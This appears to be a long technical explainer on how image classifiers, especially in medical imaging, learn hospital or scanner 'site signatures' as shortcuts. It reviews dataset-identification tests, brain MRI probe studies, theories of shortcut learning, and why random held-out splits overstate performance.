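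Software then changes the image again. Manufacturers sharpen it and adjust its contrast with methods they keep secret, and whoever publishes the data shrinks and compresses the files. Dack and Dai obtained two of their collections as PNG files, which preserve every pixel, and the other two as JPEG files, which discard fine detail. They saved everything as JPEG at one setting, but that cannot restore the detail that earlier compression had removed. The grey scale can also vary, because the standard X-ray file format has a field that records whether low values mean black or white. If export software ignores this field, the image comes out as a negative.

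Thin slices of tissue are almost colourless, so pathology laboratories stain them, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shades depend on the dyes, the staining time, the thickness of the slice and the machine that photographs the slide, so a laboratory's slides can have a recognisable colour.

Finally, hospitals treat different people. Rafferty and Rajan give the ages and sexes of patients in the three collections that record them, after they had selected images for their own experiments:

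| | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 19.1% | 31.8% | 6.3% |
| 40 to 65 | 48.6% | 56.3% | 31.1% |
| Over 65 | 32.3% | 11.9% | 62.6% |
| Male | 65.6% | 54.6% | 47.1% |

If a test set had equal numbers of patients from each collection, always guessing the collection where the patient's age band is most common would be right 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Age changes the heart, bones and lungs, so a network can get some information about age from the anatomy. Adjusting the contrast or cropping the corners would not remove these signs of age.

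### Measuring the signature by naming the source

Researchers measure the combined strength of these clues by training a classifier to identify the source of an image, then testing it on images it hasn't seen. With N equally large sources, guessing is right 1/N of the time, so higher accuracy means the images contain something specific to their source.

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced this test for ordinary photographs in 2011 and called it "Name That Dataset". *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) reports that Torralba and Efros used simple numerical descriptions of images from 12 collections and scored well above chance. They attributed the result to differences in subject matter, photographic style and framing. Computer-vision researchers responded by building much larger and more varied collections.

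Those collections are also easy to tell apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images from each of three web-scale collections: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both gathered from the wider internet). The network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of unseen images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They repeated the test with every combination of three collections from a set of six. Accuracy was above 62% for all 20 combinations and above 80% for 16 of them.

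To check the test, Liu and He drew three "collections" at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise up to 10,000 training images per set perfectly, but it scored about 33% on unseen images, which is chance for three sets. The test therefore does not produce high scores when the collections have no systematic differences.

People find it hard to identify an image's source. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% accuracy, while a tiny network with 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. The images therefore contain clear differences that people mostly miss, so looking through a data set is a poor way to rule out a site signature.

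Liu and He suspected that the network relied on technical traces, such as those left by compression, and tested this by degrading the images. The network still reached 78.1% accuracy with heavy blurring, 75.1% with heavy noise, and 68.4% on images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They concluded that it used more than low-level traces, but did not determine exactly what it used.

### Chest X-rays

Networks identify the source of chest X-rays even more accurately than that of web photographs, although the X-rays look much more alike. Dack and Dai took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of the four public collections, resized them to the same dimensions and kept each patient's images entirely in either the training or the test data. They cropped each image to the area around the lungs and covered its top two corners with black squares to hide markers. They then removed more and more of the image to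 find out what the network needed to identify the source. The table gives the F1 score of their best network, which combines the share of a source's images that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that source. Guessing would score about 25.

| What remained of the image | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Area around the lungs, top corners covered | 99.3 |
| The same, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.7 |
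| The same, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8 |
| The same, with every pixel shuffled | 62.5 |
| Heart, lungs and nearby vessels only | 99.0 |
| Map of the organs, without the X-ray itself | 86.6 |
| Outlines of the organs only | 88.6 |

Covering the markers does not solve the problem. The shuffled-pixel result is the most striking, because shuffling destroys all shapes and textures and leaves little except the mix of grey values. Dack and Dai had also given every image the same average brightness and overall contrast, so the score of 62.5 must come largely from the finer distribution of greys, such as how many pixels are very dark compared with medium grey.

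They concluded that intensity and texture drive the differences and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. The claim about intensity and texture fits the table well, but the claim about structure goes too far, because a network scored 88.6 from outlines alone. Structure is unnecessary when texture is available, but without texture it is still enough to identify the source of most images. Some of the information in the outlines may come from the outlining software, which could make different mistakes on images from different collections.

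Randomly changing contrast, blur and texture during training did little to hide an image's source. Combining thirteen such changes with a method that blends pairs of images lowered the score for identifying the source only from 99.3 to 96.0.

Rafferty and Rajan trained a different network to identify which of the same four collections an image came from, and it obtained an overall F1 score of 0.993. They used only X-rays taken from back to front, so the network could not rely on differences in viewing direction. It correctly identified nearly every image from three of the collections and 89.7% of those from CheXpert. They describe the signals as unrelated to disease, but their experiment doesn't fully show this, because images labelled as normal made up 69% of their ChestX-ray14 data and 23% of their CheXpert data. Signs of disease would therefore also have helped to identify the source,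 which could explain a modest part of the score but not near-perfect accuracy.

### Whether the test measures what it appears to

Saleknia and Sabokrou think that the networks mostly detect the original size of the file. They argue that researchers have misread these scores, often taking a high one as evidence that collections differ in content, such as more landscapes in one and more products in another. The web collections contain images of different sizes, and researchers resize them all, usually to 224 × 224 pixels, before giving them to a network. Shrinking a large photograph and enlarging a small one leave different patterns in the pixels, and these patterns survive the blurring and noise that Liu and He used.

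Three networks trained to name the source dataset of real photographs also classified 1,000 computer-generated, meaningless textures. The textures were 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 × 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, the networks assigned 49% to 57% of them to CC. Since the textures have no content, the networks must have responded to something left by the resizing.

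In another experiment, every photograph was shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged to 224 × 224, which partly overwrites the earlier traces. Accuracy fell from between 84% and 87% to between 68% and 72%, which is still twice the level of chance. Some of the drop may come from detail lost in the shrinking.

Their most dramatic result is weaker than it looks. They shrank each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size and trained networks on the difference between the result and the original. The networks scored 88% to 89%, higher than on the photographs themselves. But this difference still contains image content, because shrinking destroys fine detail, including the edges of objects. The amount of detail lost also depends on the original size, so the procedure may make original size a stronger clue than it is in an ordinary resized image.

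Saleknia and Sabokrou instead propose grouping images by similarity, without using labels for their source. They extracted features with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, sorted the images into three groups and checked how well the groups matched the three collections. The match was 47%, not far above the 33% expected by chance. They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the supervised test suggests.

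Grouping has the opposite weakness. It follows the largest differences between images, so it can miss smaller but real ones. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features identified the source correctly 67% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou also sharpened and enlarged the DataComp images and compared them with the originals. A simple classifier told the two versions apart with 77% accuracy, while grouping scored 50%, which is chance. They see this as an advantage because the two versions have the same content, but finding a site signature requires a method that detects such differences.

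A score of 99% still shows that a network can find something in the images that identifies the hospital, although the objection is valid against using the score as evidence that the two hospitals' patients or their anatomy differ greatly. A shortcut requires only that the identifying feature correlate with the diagnosis. If a trace left by resizing does so, it is as useful to a network as a difference in patients. Saleknia and Sabokrou limit their claims to web photographs and leave medical images as an open question.

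If resizing the files before publication created part of an image collection's signature, images straight from the hospital's scanners will not have that part. Tests on public collections may then overstate how much hospitals themselves differ, but they are still valid evidence of a risk for developers who train on those collections.

### A brain-scan study with two controls

Researchers also use probes to look for the site signature inside models not trained to find it. The features of foundation models often reveal the site very clearly. This does not necessarily mean that the models learned to recognise sites during pretraining, the initial training on a large collection of images.

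*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, August 2026) tested this conclusion with brain MRI scans from ABIDE-I and ABIDE-II, two collections assembled for autism research. Rahbar compared 546 people from six sites in ABIDE-I with people from six different sites in ABIDE-II. Rahbar extracted features with three models of the same design. One was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, another was pretrained on CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random weights.

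Rahbar trained the probe on 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30%, repeated this with 50 random splits and corrected the results for chance:

```
score = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)
```

Here K is the number of sites, and balanced accuracy is the probe's accuracy at each site, averaged across sites. Guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. With six sites, a score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of about 96%.

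Rahbar measured the features at five depths in each model. The table shows the site score at the deepest level, which users most often take features from. The last row gives the best result for age, sex or autism diagnosis from any model at any depth. It is only roughly comparable with the site scores, because the age result measures how much of the variation in age the probe explains.

| | ABIDE-I | ABIDE-II |
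|---|---|---|
| Site, model pretrained on brain MRI | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Site, model pretrained on CT | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Site, untrained model | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Best result for age, sex or diagnosis | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Site was easier to predict than anything about the patient, and it could be predicted at least as well from the untrained model as from the pretrained ones. Over 200 matched splits of the ABIDE-I data, the untrained model was ahead by only 0.007 and 0.018. Untrained models of two other designs also scored above 0.9 on average at their deepest level. This is possible because a network with random weights still computes sums of pixel values, so its outputs will differ if one site's scans are brighter or have a different contrast.

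Rahbar then left out the model and shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). This leaves 1,728 numbers, too few to show much anatomy. Probes on these numbers scored 0.95 for site and 0.33 for sex, and explained only 7% of the variation in age. The test used 331 people and a single split, so the site score is uncertain by a few hundredths, but the gap between site and the other targets is far larger.

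Results were similar at higher resolution. With 4.6 times as many voxels, site scores in the deep layers were 0.93 to 0.95, and the best result for a patient characteristic rose only from 0.41 to 0.43.

To check whether the sites differed mainly in whom they scanned, Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features. The site scores stayed at or above 95% of their original values. The untrained model's score changed most, from 0.98 to 0.93. These three characteristics explain little of the signal, but others, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still contribute. Scanning the same people at several sites would separate the effects of equipment from those of patients. Rahbar cites a 2019 study that did this with another type of brain scan. It found that equipment differences and patient differences were both about as large as the effects of the psychiatric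 disorders under study.

The pattern was similar in functional MRI, which tracks brain activity over time. Rahbar predicted site from the correlations in activity between pairs of brain regions, with a score of 0.81. After five random layers, the site score fell to 0.36, but the information about age disappeared. In the untrained model for ordinary scans, by contrast, site scores rose with depth.

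### What the two controls establish

A high probe score has three possible explanations: pretraining taught the model to represent the site, the model's design preserves site information without any training, or the site is already obvious in the input. Probing an untrained model tests the first explanation, and probing the raw scans shows whether the model matters at all. In ABIDE-I, these comparisons show that the raw scans already contained the site signal and that the two pretrained models would have preserved it even without pretraining.

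Because the signal that identifies the hospital comes from the scans and not from pretraining, cleaner pretraining data is unlikely to prevent it. Developers have to remove it from either the scans or the model's features.

The evidence that pretraining adds no site information is narrower. The raw scans already scored 0.95, which left almost no room for improvement. ABIDE-II is more informative because its scores were lower, and the pretrained models did no better than the untrained one there either. But Rahbar tested only two pretrained models, both of the same design, and acknowledges that others might add site information.

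Rahbar also checked whether pretraining helped with age, sex or diagnosis. Of 30 comparisons, a pretrained model was ahead by at least 0.05 in one, and the untrained model was ahead by that much in nine. The study therefore has no example of the comparison detecting a benefit from pretraining, so it is unclear whether it would have detected one. A single random split had suggested five such benefits, which is a good reason to distrust probe results from one split.

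Rahbar did not remove the skull, correct uneven brightness or align the heads, because many users skip these steps before feeding scans to a frozen model. Some of the site signal may therefore come from differences in head position or in tissue outside the brain. Many research pipelines remove these differences before analysis, which might lower the site score.

The same questions apply to the pathology foundation models mentioned earlier, whose errors depended on the medical centre. Staining already makes slides differ in colour between laboratories, so that result alone doesn't show that pretraining created the dependence. Testing an untrained copy of each model and a probe on heavily shrunken slides would help determine whether it did.

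### The cost of removing the site

Rahbar also tried to remove site information from the features. One method trains a classifier to predict the site, removes the combinations of features the classifier relied on, and repeats until little site information is left. This lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.07. Another method, ComBat, adjusts the average and spread of each feature to match across sites, and it lowered the score to zero.

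To see whether this helped, Rahbar trained classifiers on all sites but one and tested them on the site left out. Balanced accuracy for predicting sex rose from 0.580 to 0.626 with the first method and to 0.616 with ComBat. The methods did no visible harm, but neither produced a statistically significant gain for sex or for autism diagnosis.

To outline the structures of the brain, Rahbar added a second network, a decoder, that turns the features into a map of brain regions. Rahbar measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the map overlaps perfectly with the reference and 0 when there is no overlap. Removing information about the site from the deepest features did not change the score, but removing it at all five depths reduced the score on unseen sites from 0.84 to 0.18. The score for the hippocampus fell from 0.83 to almost zero, while the score for the white matter of the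 cerebrum only fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen combinations left the Dice score at 0.83, so the loss was not simply due to having fewer features. Rahbar concludes that the features that reveal the site also describe anatomy. This is plausible, since contrast between tissues differs by scanner and also makes a structure's edge visible. But Rahbar trained the decoder on the original features and then removed the site information from its input. A decoder trained on the altered features might recover some of the loss, so the drop to 0.18 probably overstates how much anatomical information the removal destroyed.

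## Why training favours the site signal over the disease signal

Although a network that can identify the hospital from an image does not have to use that information in its diagnosis, doing so minimises the training loss when each hospital supplies only positive or only negative cases. A classifier with two inputs is enough to show this.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose software reduces each image to two numbers, a disease feature d and a site feature s. The disease feature averages +½ in diseased patients and −½ in healthy ones, and the site feature averages +2 at hospital A and −2 at hospital B. Both features vary independently around these averages, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Half the patients are diseased and all come from A, while the other half are healthy and all come from B. The two classes are therefore 1 standard deviation apart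 on the disease feature and 4 apart on the site feature.

The best classifier ranks patients by their odds of being diseased. For a feature x that averages +m in one class and −m in the other, the two bell curves give:

```
log [ p(x | diseased) / p(x | healthy) ] = ½(x + m)² − ½(x − m)² = 2mx
```

This comes to d for the disease feature (m = ½) and 4s for the site feature (m = 2). Because the features are independent within each class, the two terms add:

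```
log odds of disease = d + 4s
```

The best classifier gives the site feature four times the weight of the disease feature. No other rule, however complicated, has a higher AUC on data like these.

That AUC is the chance that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one. Each patient's score has a variance of 1² + 4² = 17, so the difference between two patients' scores has a variance of 34 and a standard deviation of 5.83. The AUC is therefore Φ(average difference / 5.83), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

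| Test | Average difference in score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, split as in training | 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 | Φ(2.92) = 0.998 |
| Patients from a single hospital | 1 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 1 | Φ(0.17) = 0.57 |
| Hospitals swap classes | 1 × 1 − 4 × 4 = −15 | Φ(−2.57) = 0.005 |

The disease feature alone has an AUC of Φ(1/√2) = 0.76 in all three tests. Within a single hospital, the site feature is pure noise, but the classifier gives it four times the weight of the disease feature. At hospital A, the classifier would label 98% of diseased patients and 97% of healthy ones as diseased.

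The classifier has not overfitted, because its weights come from the exact distributions. Dropping the disease feature would lower the internal AUC by less than 0.001. The shortcut is the optimal solution to the problem the developers posed, which was to separate these two groups of patients using any available signal.

### What a partial split leaves to the training procedure

With a partial split, the optimal classifier is much less harmful. Take the two hospitals from earlier, with disease rates of 30% and 10%, and suppose the classifier can tell with certainty which hospital an image came from. The odds of disease are 3/7 at A and 1/9 at B, so the best classifier computes d and adds 1.35 (the log of the ratio of those odds) for every patient from A. Adding the same amount for every patient at a hospital doesn't change their ranking, so the within-site AUC is still 0.76.

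The jointly trained pneumonia network behaved roughly like this, since it ranked patients within each hospital about as well as the single-hospital networks did. But when a network trained on a partial split gets worse at ranking patients within a hospital, the cause must be something other than optimal use of the site, such as limited data or the way training adjusts the weights. Most theory of shortcut learning deals with the latter.

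### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that works, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature. The simplest features need only one piece, a single cut-off, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes occupy five alternating bands, needs four.

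One of their experiments amounts to a complete label split. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs between test images hardly changed the scores, while swapping the digits made them useless. A network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4%, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

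Simplicity bias can also lower a network's accuracy on data from the same distribution as its training data. In another experiment, a simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of several more complex 7-slab features allowed 100%. Networks trained on all of them ignored the better features and reached only about 95% on test data, even after the researchers searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple feature, so optimal weighting of the features can't explain the lower accuracy.

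Shah and colleagues proved a version of the effect for a small network with one simple feature, one 3-slab feature and many noise features. After training, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √D, where D is the number of inputs. This may be because early updates respond mainly to differences between class averages. In a 3-slab feature, one class lies in the middle and the other lies on both sides, so both have the same average. A difference in brightness between scanners shifts the averages, whereas a small tumour that can appear anywhere in an organ barely changes the average value of any pixel.

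A newer theorem covers training to the end and is closer to the hospital problem. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a label that depends on whether two inputs have the same sign or opposite signs, so neither input is informative alone. A third input matches the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. When λ is small enough, a two-layer network gets nearly every matching case right and nearly every exception wrong, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the third input were absent.

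The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, which corresponds to a nearly complete split. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that, with a fixed share of exceptions, the network keeps the shortcut but eventually learns the true rule as well, in a separate group of hidden units. This suggests that a modest number of diseased patients from the "healthy" hospital could greatly help a network learn the disease signal, although the theorem concerns an artificial task.

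### Gradient starvation

Once a network classifies a case correctly and confidently, that case contributes little to further training. The standard penalty, cross-entropy, depends on the margin m, which is positive when the network's answer is right and grows with its confidence:

```
penalty = log(1 + e^(−m))
size of the push on the weights ∝ 1 / (1 + e^m)
```

The push is 0.5 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5. If the network reaches m = 5 on every case by first learning to recognise the hospital, the push towards learning the disease falls to about one seventy-fifth of its original size. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

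Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features in the training data, and z₂ the trained network's response to the second. The first feature starves the second if

```
dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0
```

Strengthening the first feature makes the network respond less to the second, even though the second has not changed. This has been proved for cases where the first feature is stronger and the two overlap slightly across training cases. The proof assumes a very wide network, so that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights.

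One simple demonstration used points on a plane. When the two classes interlocked, a network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the points were shifted slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes along the horizontal axis, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

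They also coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test, and one trained on grey images scored 73.0%. This is weak evidence for starvation, because the researchers had deliberately corrupted a quarter of the labels. The digit's shape therefore matched the label only 75% of the time, so colour was the better predictor in training and even an optimal classifier would have relied on it.

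Photographs of celebrities give a fairer test because the label, hair colour, is visible in the picture. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network classified 94.6% of all test images correctly, but only 40.4% of those in the worst group. Adding a penalty on large outputs, so that images the network already classifies confidently continue to influence training, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. The researchers tuned the penalty separately for each hair colour, so part of the gain may come from correcting the imbalance between hair colours.

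### Availability against predictivity

A feature can also win because the network can extract it easily. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data from two bell-curve features, as in the worked example, and then multiplied one of them by a constant before giving the data to a network. Multiplying a feature by 64 adds no information, so the optimal classifier relies on it no more than before. Any extra reliance must come from the network:

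```
shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier
```

Reliance compares how closely the model's decisions follow a rule based only on the shortcut with how closely they follow one based only on the other feature. The bias runs from −1 to +1.

When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the larger feature even when it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one such network. Linear models showed little bias. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network also relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably.

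For a very wide two-layer network, Hermann and colleagues derived which feature wins. If aᵢ is the amplification of feature i and μᵢ is half the distance between its class averages, the difference in the network's sensitivity to the two features has the same sign as

```
a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²
```

A feature that predicts the label 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that predicts it 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this formula, training favours the weaker predictor once it is about 1.24 times as large as the stronger one. The formula gives only which feature training favours, not how strongly, and its derivation relies on several approximations.

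A site signature is likely to be highly available because much of it is spread over the whole image, while a lung nodule covers only a small part. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes chest X-ray networks trained on data in which every diseased image had an artificial mark. When the mark was noise spread across the image, classifiers attached to the earliest layers were already overconfident. When the marks were small and local, the overconfidence appeared mainly in later layers.

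A probe could read the site from the untrained brain-scan model far better than age, sex or diagnosis. According to Hermann and colleagues, experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in 2020 found that when two features were equally predictive, networks usually came to represent the one a linear classifier could read more easily before training. Together, these results suggest that the site signal has an advantage before training begins, though neither study tested this by training a network on positive and negative cases from different hospitals.

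### When the disease feature would be enough

In the worked example, the site feature was the better predictor. But some diseases are clear enough in the image that a network could reach zero error without using the site. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why training still produces shortcuts in such cases.

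In one experiment, a linear model was trained on 1,000 cases with 300 inputs each. One input, the stable feature, always equalled the label, which was +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large but matched the label in only 90% of cases. The other 298 were noise. The model classified every training case correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It correctly classified about 90% of the new cases where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the others, although the stable feature alone would have classified them all correctly.

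Their explanation is the margin. When some linear rule classifies every training case correctly, gradient training with cross-entropy moves towards the solution of this problem:

```
minimise ‖w‖²   subject to   yᵢ (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1   for every case i
```

Here w is the list of weights, and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. Training favours rules that achieve a margin of 1 with small weights, and a larger feature needs a smaller weight. The stable feature needs a weight of 1, which adds 1² = 1 to ‖w‖². The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01.

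The shortcut misclassifies the exceptions, but the model can memorise them through their noise. With ten exceptions among 1,000 cases, and 10,000 noise inputs, small weights spread over the noise can correct the exceptions without much disturbing the other cases. The squared weights of the whole solution sum to roughly 0.02, far less than for the correct rule. Puli and colleagues proved that the model depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when the exceptions are few, the noise inputs are numerous enough and the shortcut is large enough. The result does not require more weights than training cases, so the model's size does not explain it.

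The theorem assumes at least one exception, so it covers a partial split. The same principle applies to a complete split, where there are no exceptions to memorise. If we ignore the noise, the solution with the smallest weight norm gets 100/101 of its margin from the shortcut and 1/101 from the stable feature.

This account also suggests changing the penalty to discourage margins that are larger than necessary, so that the cases the shortcut gets right can no longer have larger margins than the exceptions. Puli and colleagues tested four such penalties on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, in which the background usually matches the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two runs. This result fits the theory, but the theory doesn't guarantee the same benefit for a complete split, where a rule based on either feature can give all cases the same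 margin.

Large margins are not the whole explanation, according to Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They treat the training data as clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. For a linear model trained on squared error, with cluster centres at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

```
π_k ‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k ‖μ_k‖²)
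```

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k is its centre and σ² is the average scatter within clusters. Suppose a typical cluster holds 47.5% of the cases, an exceptional one holds 2.5%, and both centres have length 1. If the scatter is also 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of 13. If the scatter is 0.01, the ratio falls to 1.4. Large clusters therefore dominate when patients within them vary a lot, and Lim and colleagues show that the preference can persist when a penalty controls the margin.

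A very wide network learns the shortcut first when it is more strongly present in the data than the disease signal. The error along each direction in the data shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly that direction is present. If λ is four times as large for the shortcut as for the disease signal, the disease error is still 32% of its original size when the shortcut error has fallen to 1%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar early advantage for the shortcut under related assumptions.

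The theories overlap, but "simple" refers to the shape of a boundary in one, the size of a feature in another and the number of similar cases in a third. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the start of training and does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. The 2026 result on nearly complete splits partly answers this objection, because in that analysis the suppression lasts until the end of the training run.

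### Whether harder tasks invite more shortcut use

On all these accounts, a network should rely more on the site when the disease is harder to detect. This fits the finding that pooling hospitals usually helped for cardiomegaly but often hurt for pneumonia. *Name that manufacturer* (Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues, 2020) deliberately varied the difficulty, using 782 head-CT scans from two Boston hospitals, half from General Electric (GE) scanners and half from Siemens. A small network identified the manufacturer with 98% to 99% accuracy.

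The researchers then inserted an artificial sphere, resembling a tumour or a bleed, into half of the scans from each manufacturer. In the easy task, all the spheres were large and bright. In the medium task, 20% were smaller and fainter, and in the hard task, 35% were. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the six best models for each task.

| Task | Trained on GE, tested on GE | Trained on GE, tested on Siemens | Trained on Siemens, tested on Siemens | Trained on Siemens, tested on GE |
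|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.987 | 0.919 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Medium | 0.974 | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.890 |
| Hard | 0.957 | 0.784 | 0.772 | 0.717 |

When models trained on GE scans were tested on another manufacturer's scans, their performance fell by 0.068 in the first task, 0.148 in the second and 0.173 in the third. Models trained on Siemens scans did slightly better on GE scans in the first two tasks and lost 0.055 in the third. Biondetti and colleagues conclude that manufacturer bias is related to task difficulty, but only the models trained on GE scans show a steady trend.

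The study also tests the prediction only indirectly. Spheres were equally common in both manufacturers' scans, so the manufacturer offered no shortcut. The effect that grew with difficulty was domain shift. Training was also unstable, and the researchers trained about 300 models because many failed on the harder tasks. On the hard task, models trained on both manufacturers' scans scored 0.801 on GE scans, compared with 0.957 for models trained on GE scans alone. A direct test would put all the spheres in one manufacturer's scans at each level of difficulty, then measure how well the models find spheres within each manufacturer's scans.

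### Model size, pretraining and optimiser

Making the model smaller does not remove the shortcut under a complete split, since the classifier in the worked example learns it with only two weights. For partial splits, the evidence on size is mixed. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, shortcut bias increased with the number of layers. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) cites work suggesting that very large models rely on spurious correlations because training discourages them from memorising exceptions. But in the experiment with the 95% feature, test accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 94.9% when Shah and colleagues varied both width and depth. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a finding that more accurate image models rely less on backgrounds, but this does not show that larger models are safer, because accuracy is not the same as size.

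Pretraining could help or harm, depending on whether it makes signs of disease or the site easier to extract. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, were still sensitive to the availability of the background. *Corner Cases* also cites a comparison in which the training data affected reliance on spurious features more than the training method did. Neither result comes from a hospital split, where the useful test would be to compare how the same network performs on patients from a single site with and without pretraining.

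The training method can still make a large difference. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs by more than 20 percentage points. The optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, also matters. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), the widely used optimiser Adam resists simplicity bias better than plain gradient descent and performs better on several data sets with spurious correlations.

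That advantage may depend on the strength of the shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), which gives a scanner's imprint on a medical image as an example of a spurious feature, describes digit images with an added pixel that predicts the label. When the pixel was faint, plain stochastic gradient descent could do better than Adam and a newer optimiser, Muon, because gradient descent favours the dominant feature, which was the digit. As the pixel became brighter, gradient descent favoured the pixel instead, and Muon did better because it learned both features at once.

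## Why held-out tests miss the shortcut, and what external tests add

An ordinary held-out test catches overfitting but misses a site shortcut, because test cases drawn at random from the same pool as the training cases have the same link between hospital and diagnosis.

### What a random split preserves

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 diseased patients and hospital B supplies 1,000 healthy ones, and the developers hold out a random fifth for testing. The test set will have about 200 diseased patients from A and 200 healthy patients from B. Only a healthy patient from A or a diseased patient from B could show that a model is recognising the hospital instead of the disease, and the pool has neither. If each hospital supplies a few patients of the other kind, the test set will include some of them, but in about the same proportion as the training set, so they may have little effect on the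 average score.

Splitting the data by patient prevents a network from scoring well by recognising people whose X-rays are in both the training and test sets, but it doesn't prevent the network from using differences between hospitals. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, give the example of CheXNet, a chest X-ray model whose developers first split their data by image. They corrected this by splitting by patient, but the model still failed at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues also split their data by patient, and the pooled test still greatly overstated their network's performance.

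Cross-validation has the same weakness. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) points out that it assumes training and test data come from the same source. With pooled data, each round tests the model on hospitals it has already seen, so, according to *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024), the score is likely to be too high for a new hospital. Averaging over more rounds makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

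The inflated score can also do harm before the final test. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) warns that developers need to check for shortcuts when choosing the best model and setting its decision threshold.

### Splitting the AUC into pairs

Because the AUC compares pairs of diseased and healthy patients, some from one hospital and others from two, a pooled AUC has two parts:

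```
pooled AUC = λ × within-site AUC + (1 − λ) × between-site AUC
```

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both patients come from the same site. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove a more detailed version for any number of groups. They believe it is the first formal decomposition, but *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) already gave the formula for two groups.

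The site-only rule gives every image from the same site the same score, so its within-site AUC is exactly 0.5. A higher within-site AUC must come from something else in the image, though that could be another shortcut, such as the hospital department.

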